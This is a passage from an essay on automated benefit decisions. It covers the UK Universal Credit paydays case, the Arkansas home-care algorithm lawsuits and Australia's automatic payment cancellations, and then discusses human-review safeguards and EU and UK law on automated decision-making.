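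The judges accepted part of this argument. A lower court had held that the regulation already allowed officials to adjust wages that belonged to another period. Lady Justice Rose disagreed, because that reading gave no guidance on when to adjust. A tradesman may receive a lump sum for months of work, and a computer could not decide which months the money was for. On her reading, the program had applied the regulation correctly.

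But she also held that the minister's refusal to add a narrow exception was irrational, which is very hard to prove in English law. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and the date of Easter can be calculated decades ahead. The regulations already contained exceptions for other groups, and the department had made many later changes without "fatally upsetting the computer". She thought the program could recognise two roughly equal payments near the end of a period and move the second into the next period. Lord Justice Underhill added that a workable system may need firm rules that are hard on some people, but this rule did severe and predictable harm to a very large number, and the harm served no purpose of the scheme.

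The design of the computer system, which Meers blames in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, was only part of the cause, because a clerk applying the same regulation by hand would have reached the same figures. Automation mattered more afterwards, when its cost became the department's main reason for not changing the regulation.

Johnson's case mainly involved a missing rule. One official argued that the department had no predictable way to identify people with monthly pay, which would have made the problem a missing term. Rose found this hard to understand, because the payments followed an obvious pattern. The tax authority had told employers to report the contractual payday even when they paid early. If all employers had done so, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those whose contracts named the last working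 day.

The case was also an ordinary one. About three-quarters of British employees are paid monthly, and a payroll survey found that the last working day was by far the most common monthly payday. Yet the court saw no evidence that anyone had explained the problem to ministers before the scheme began. Officials had considered weekends when planning the department's own payments, and slides from a January 2012 workshop estimated that 30 million benefit payments a year would go out up to three days early. That month the minister also wanted to let people with monthly pay align their assessment periods with their paydays, but the department later rejected the idea. The department knew of the problem by April 2018, when the women went to court, and defended its position for two more years.

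Three days after the judgment, a minister announced that the department would not appeal (UK Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2020). In October the department introduced regulations that let it move a wage payment to a different assessment period. It had told Parliament that the judgment affected "a small minority of claimants". This was fair as a percentage, since 85,000 is about 1.3% of the 6.5 million households the department expected the benefit to cover, but it was still a large number of people.

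The fix applied mostly to future cases. When an MP asked about compensation for earlier losses, a minister told the UK Parliament that the new legislation would correct such cases in future. At least one claimant had to go to a tribunal about past awards. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023), a judge found four decisions from 2020 unlawful and ordered the department to remake them.

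### Hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas runs a programme that pays for caregivers so that disabled and elderly people can live at home instead of in an institution. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her professional judgment to set their weekly hours of care. The state then began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups to set the hours. Almost half the people on the programme then had their services reduced, according to *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a ruling by the federal Eighth Circuit appeals court on a later dispute.

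*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how a state uses an algorithm to set people's hours of care. An assessor asks a long list of questions and types in the answers. The algorithm uses about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category, much as a flowchart would, and the state decides how many hours each category receives. On a few items, a score of three instead of four could reduce some people's care by dozens of hours a month.

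Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week, the maximum. Her condition had not improved, but the new system gave her 32. When she protested, the assessor replied, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Winograd had predicted this answer almost word for word, and Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who represented people on the programme, heard much the same from the nurses.

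Lawsuits revealed several faults. The company that installed the software had used a version of the algorithm that left out diabetes. Brant Fries, who leads the research group that designed the algorithm, calculated that this omission had harmed about 19 percent of all beneficiaries. He did not call it an error, since New York used the same version, but he wrote that the version with diabetes suited Arkansas slightly better. The company admitted that it had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

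Another fault came from the wording of the assessment. One item covered foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a person had none because they were an amputee. The answer was literally true, but it hid a need for help. As with Winograd's "Is the patient eating?", the right answer depends on why someone is asking. De Liban collected this example while suing the state, so it does not show how common such answers were.

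These failures needed different repairs. The company could correct the code for cerebral palsy once somebody found the mistake. For diabetes, the state had to choose between two versions of the algorithm, and it apparently had not known it was making a choice. The amputee needed a better question or an assessor allowed to depart from the existing one.

Fries had advised the state to give people some room to adjust the results and to introduce changes gradually, but he told Lecher that officials did not listen. They wanted less discretion because they believed the nurses' decisions were open to favouritism. The people who lost hours replied that the state had no evidence of this. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal official told the state it "may not use nurse discretion" to allocate hours, because the federal government would not approve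 a subjective method.

A formula treats identical answers identically, but its decisions are consistent only if assessors record the same condition the same way. De Liban found people whose scores differed wildly between assessments even though their condition had not changed. Fries said studies suggest this rarely happens.

Nobody at the agency seems to have noticed the faults before the lawsuits. At a trial in federal court, De Liban asked Fries, the algorithm's designer, to work out the category of Ethel Jacobs, a plaintiff, himself from her assessment. Fries found a mistake, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the system had used the wrong calculation for her and promised to restore her hours.

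The courts ruled on how the state had introduced and explained the algorithm:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Federal trial court | The state must explain in plain terms why it is reducing a person's hours |
| February 2017 | State trial court | The state may not reassess seven people or cut their hours for now |
| November 2017 | Arkansas Supreme Court | The temporary order stands |
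| May 2018 | State trial court | The state gave the public too little notice of the new method and may not use it until it adopts the rule properly |

The Eighth Circuit's later ruling describes the first decision, and the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* gives the state's account of the other trial-court orders. Justia's case summary, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, adds that the plaintiffs reported an average cut of 43 percent. After the May 2018 ruling, the department tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt (Associated Press, 2018), though the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt order.

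The court barred the algorithm until the state had followed the proper procedure, though De Liban writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that the court threw it out. None of these rulings decided how many hours a person with diabetes should receive. Judges can check whether a notice is clear much more easily than whether a formula is fair. The order on notices was still useful because a letter that names the health condition and the reason for a cut gives its reader a chance to spot a mistake.

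In 2019 Arkansas switched to another algorithmic assessment. De Liban told The Markup (*Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020) that the new system removed about 30 percent of the people who had previously qualified. Three people then sued because the state had cut or ended their care while their appeals were pending, although the rules require care to continue during a timely appeal. They went without services for two or three months. They alleged that the state's computers were programmed to make each cut within ten days of the notice, whether or not the person had appealed.

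The state conceded that it had cut their care by mistake. The Eighth Circuit let the case go ahead without deciding whether the other allegations were true, and the state settled for almost $500,000. It also agreed to fix its appeals process, explain cuts better and keep statistics. Similar disputes continue elsewhere. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) announces a lawsuit over an algorithm that Nebraska uses to allocate home care.

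### A choice that the law required

In Australia, people who receive unemployment payments have to meet conditions such as attending appointments. A computer system records their failures and applies penalties, the most severe of which is cancelling the payment. In April 2022, an amendment to the law gave officials discretion over some of these cancellations, so that they would have to consider a person's circumstances first, but the system went on cancelling payments automatically.

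In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, reported that 964 people had lost their payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. The responsible department had learned of the legal problem months before it paused these cancellations. The agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations.

A better rule could not have replaced the missing human judgment, because the law now required somebody to consider each case. The Australian system could have stopped and waited for an official's decision, just as the British nationality program left the minister's discretion to the minister. This would have added little work, since 964 cancellations over 27 months is about 36 a month.

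### Which safeguards would have helped?

An agency can limit automation to decisions that leave no room for discretion and depend on facts that everyone records the same way. That limit would have kept a person involved in the Australian cancellations, but it would not have protected Johnson, because adding up a month's wages looks like a suitable task for a computer.

A form can also include an "other" answer that sends the case to a person. The assessor who met the amputee could then have reported that the question about feet did not fit. The proof about fixed vocabularies shows that a program cannot distinguish an unusual case from an ordinary one with the same description, so someone who knows the missing fact has to refer the case. Dobbs knew immediately that 32 hours would not be enough, but she had no way to enter the reason into the algorithm.

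A program can flag unusual cases itself when the relevant facts are in its data. In 2012, officials told the British minister that Universal Credit could flag unusually large changes in earnings for investigation. A wage that doubles one month and falls to zero the next would have been easy to flag. Arkansas could have compared each new allocation with the previous one and checked every large cut where the person's health had not changed. Dobbs's hours fell by 43 percent, so her case would have been among the first checked.

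A person who reviews an automated decision must be able to change it. In about 2011, Idaho introduced a formula for home care funding, and some people's funds fell by as much as 42 percent. The state called the formula a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, officials who heard appeals would say it was "beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality of this result". A later lawsuit revealed that the formula was built on data so flawed that the state had thrown most of it away.

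Appeals did little better in Arkansas, where only nine of 196 people won at one stage, most of them on procedural grounds with a lawyer's help. The software contained a coding error that affected hundreds of people, and neither they nor the officials who heard appeals could have recognised it from the result. The low success rate therefore does not show that the original decisions were right.

Experiments and field studies suggest that reviewers catch some of an automated system's errors but often follow its wrong answers. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Expertise reduced this drop but did not prevent it, as very experienced radiologists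 fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found a more encouraging result in 2020, when they studied staff in a Pennsylvania county who decided which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the risk scores the staff saw were wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

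One likely reason for the difference is that the Pennsylvania staff had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. The officers who doubted the false missile warning in 1960 also drew on facts from outside the system. A reviewer who sees only the program's inputs and its answer has much less information. Neither study involved benefit officials, who may have less time for each case and less freedom to disagree.

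Correcting cases one at a time can also hide a fault. The British department had a workaround to avoid wrongly capping the benefits of some people whose wages seemed to disappear for a month. Staff therefore knew about these cases, but the regulation stayed the same. If an agency logs every exception with a reason, it can count them to see when many people need the same correction. The agency also has to make a particular person responsible for acting on the log, as Digital did with the faults in R1. This is a practical answer to Winograd's worry that nobody is responsible for a result.

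The Australian system was working as its builders had intended, so a log would not have revealed the problem quickly. The agency needed to check its programs whenever the law changed. Catala's method of writing code beside the article of law it applies would make this easier, because the agency would know which code to review when an article was amended.

### What the law requires in the EU and the UK

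In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

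The rule covers both hand-written and learned programs because it depends on how the organisation makes the decision, not on how the program works. An organisation cannot always avoid the rule by adding a person at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of this article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow automated decisions in more situations, but keep tighter limits where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. People must receive information about significant decisions of this kind and be able to comment on them, obtain human intervention and contest them. These rules also apply to hand-written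 programs.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is narrower in this respect because it defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its outputs. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules people have defined, but includes knowledge-based systems that infer from encoded knowledge. An expert system like MYCIN would probably count as AI, while a simple benefits calculator probably would not. Among the systems it covers, the Act classes those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires record-keeping and human oversight for them.

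A right to human intervention helps most when the reviewer is allowed to reach a different answer. It would have helped the Australians, because the law gave officials a choice. It would not have been enough for Johnson before the regulations changed, because on the Court of Appeal's reading, an official who reviewed her award would have had to count both months' wages in the same period, as the computer had done.
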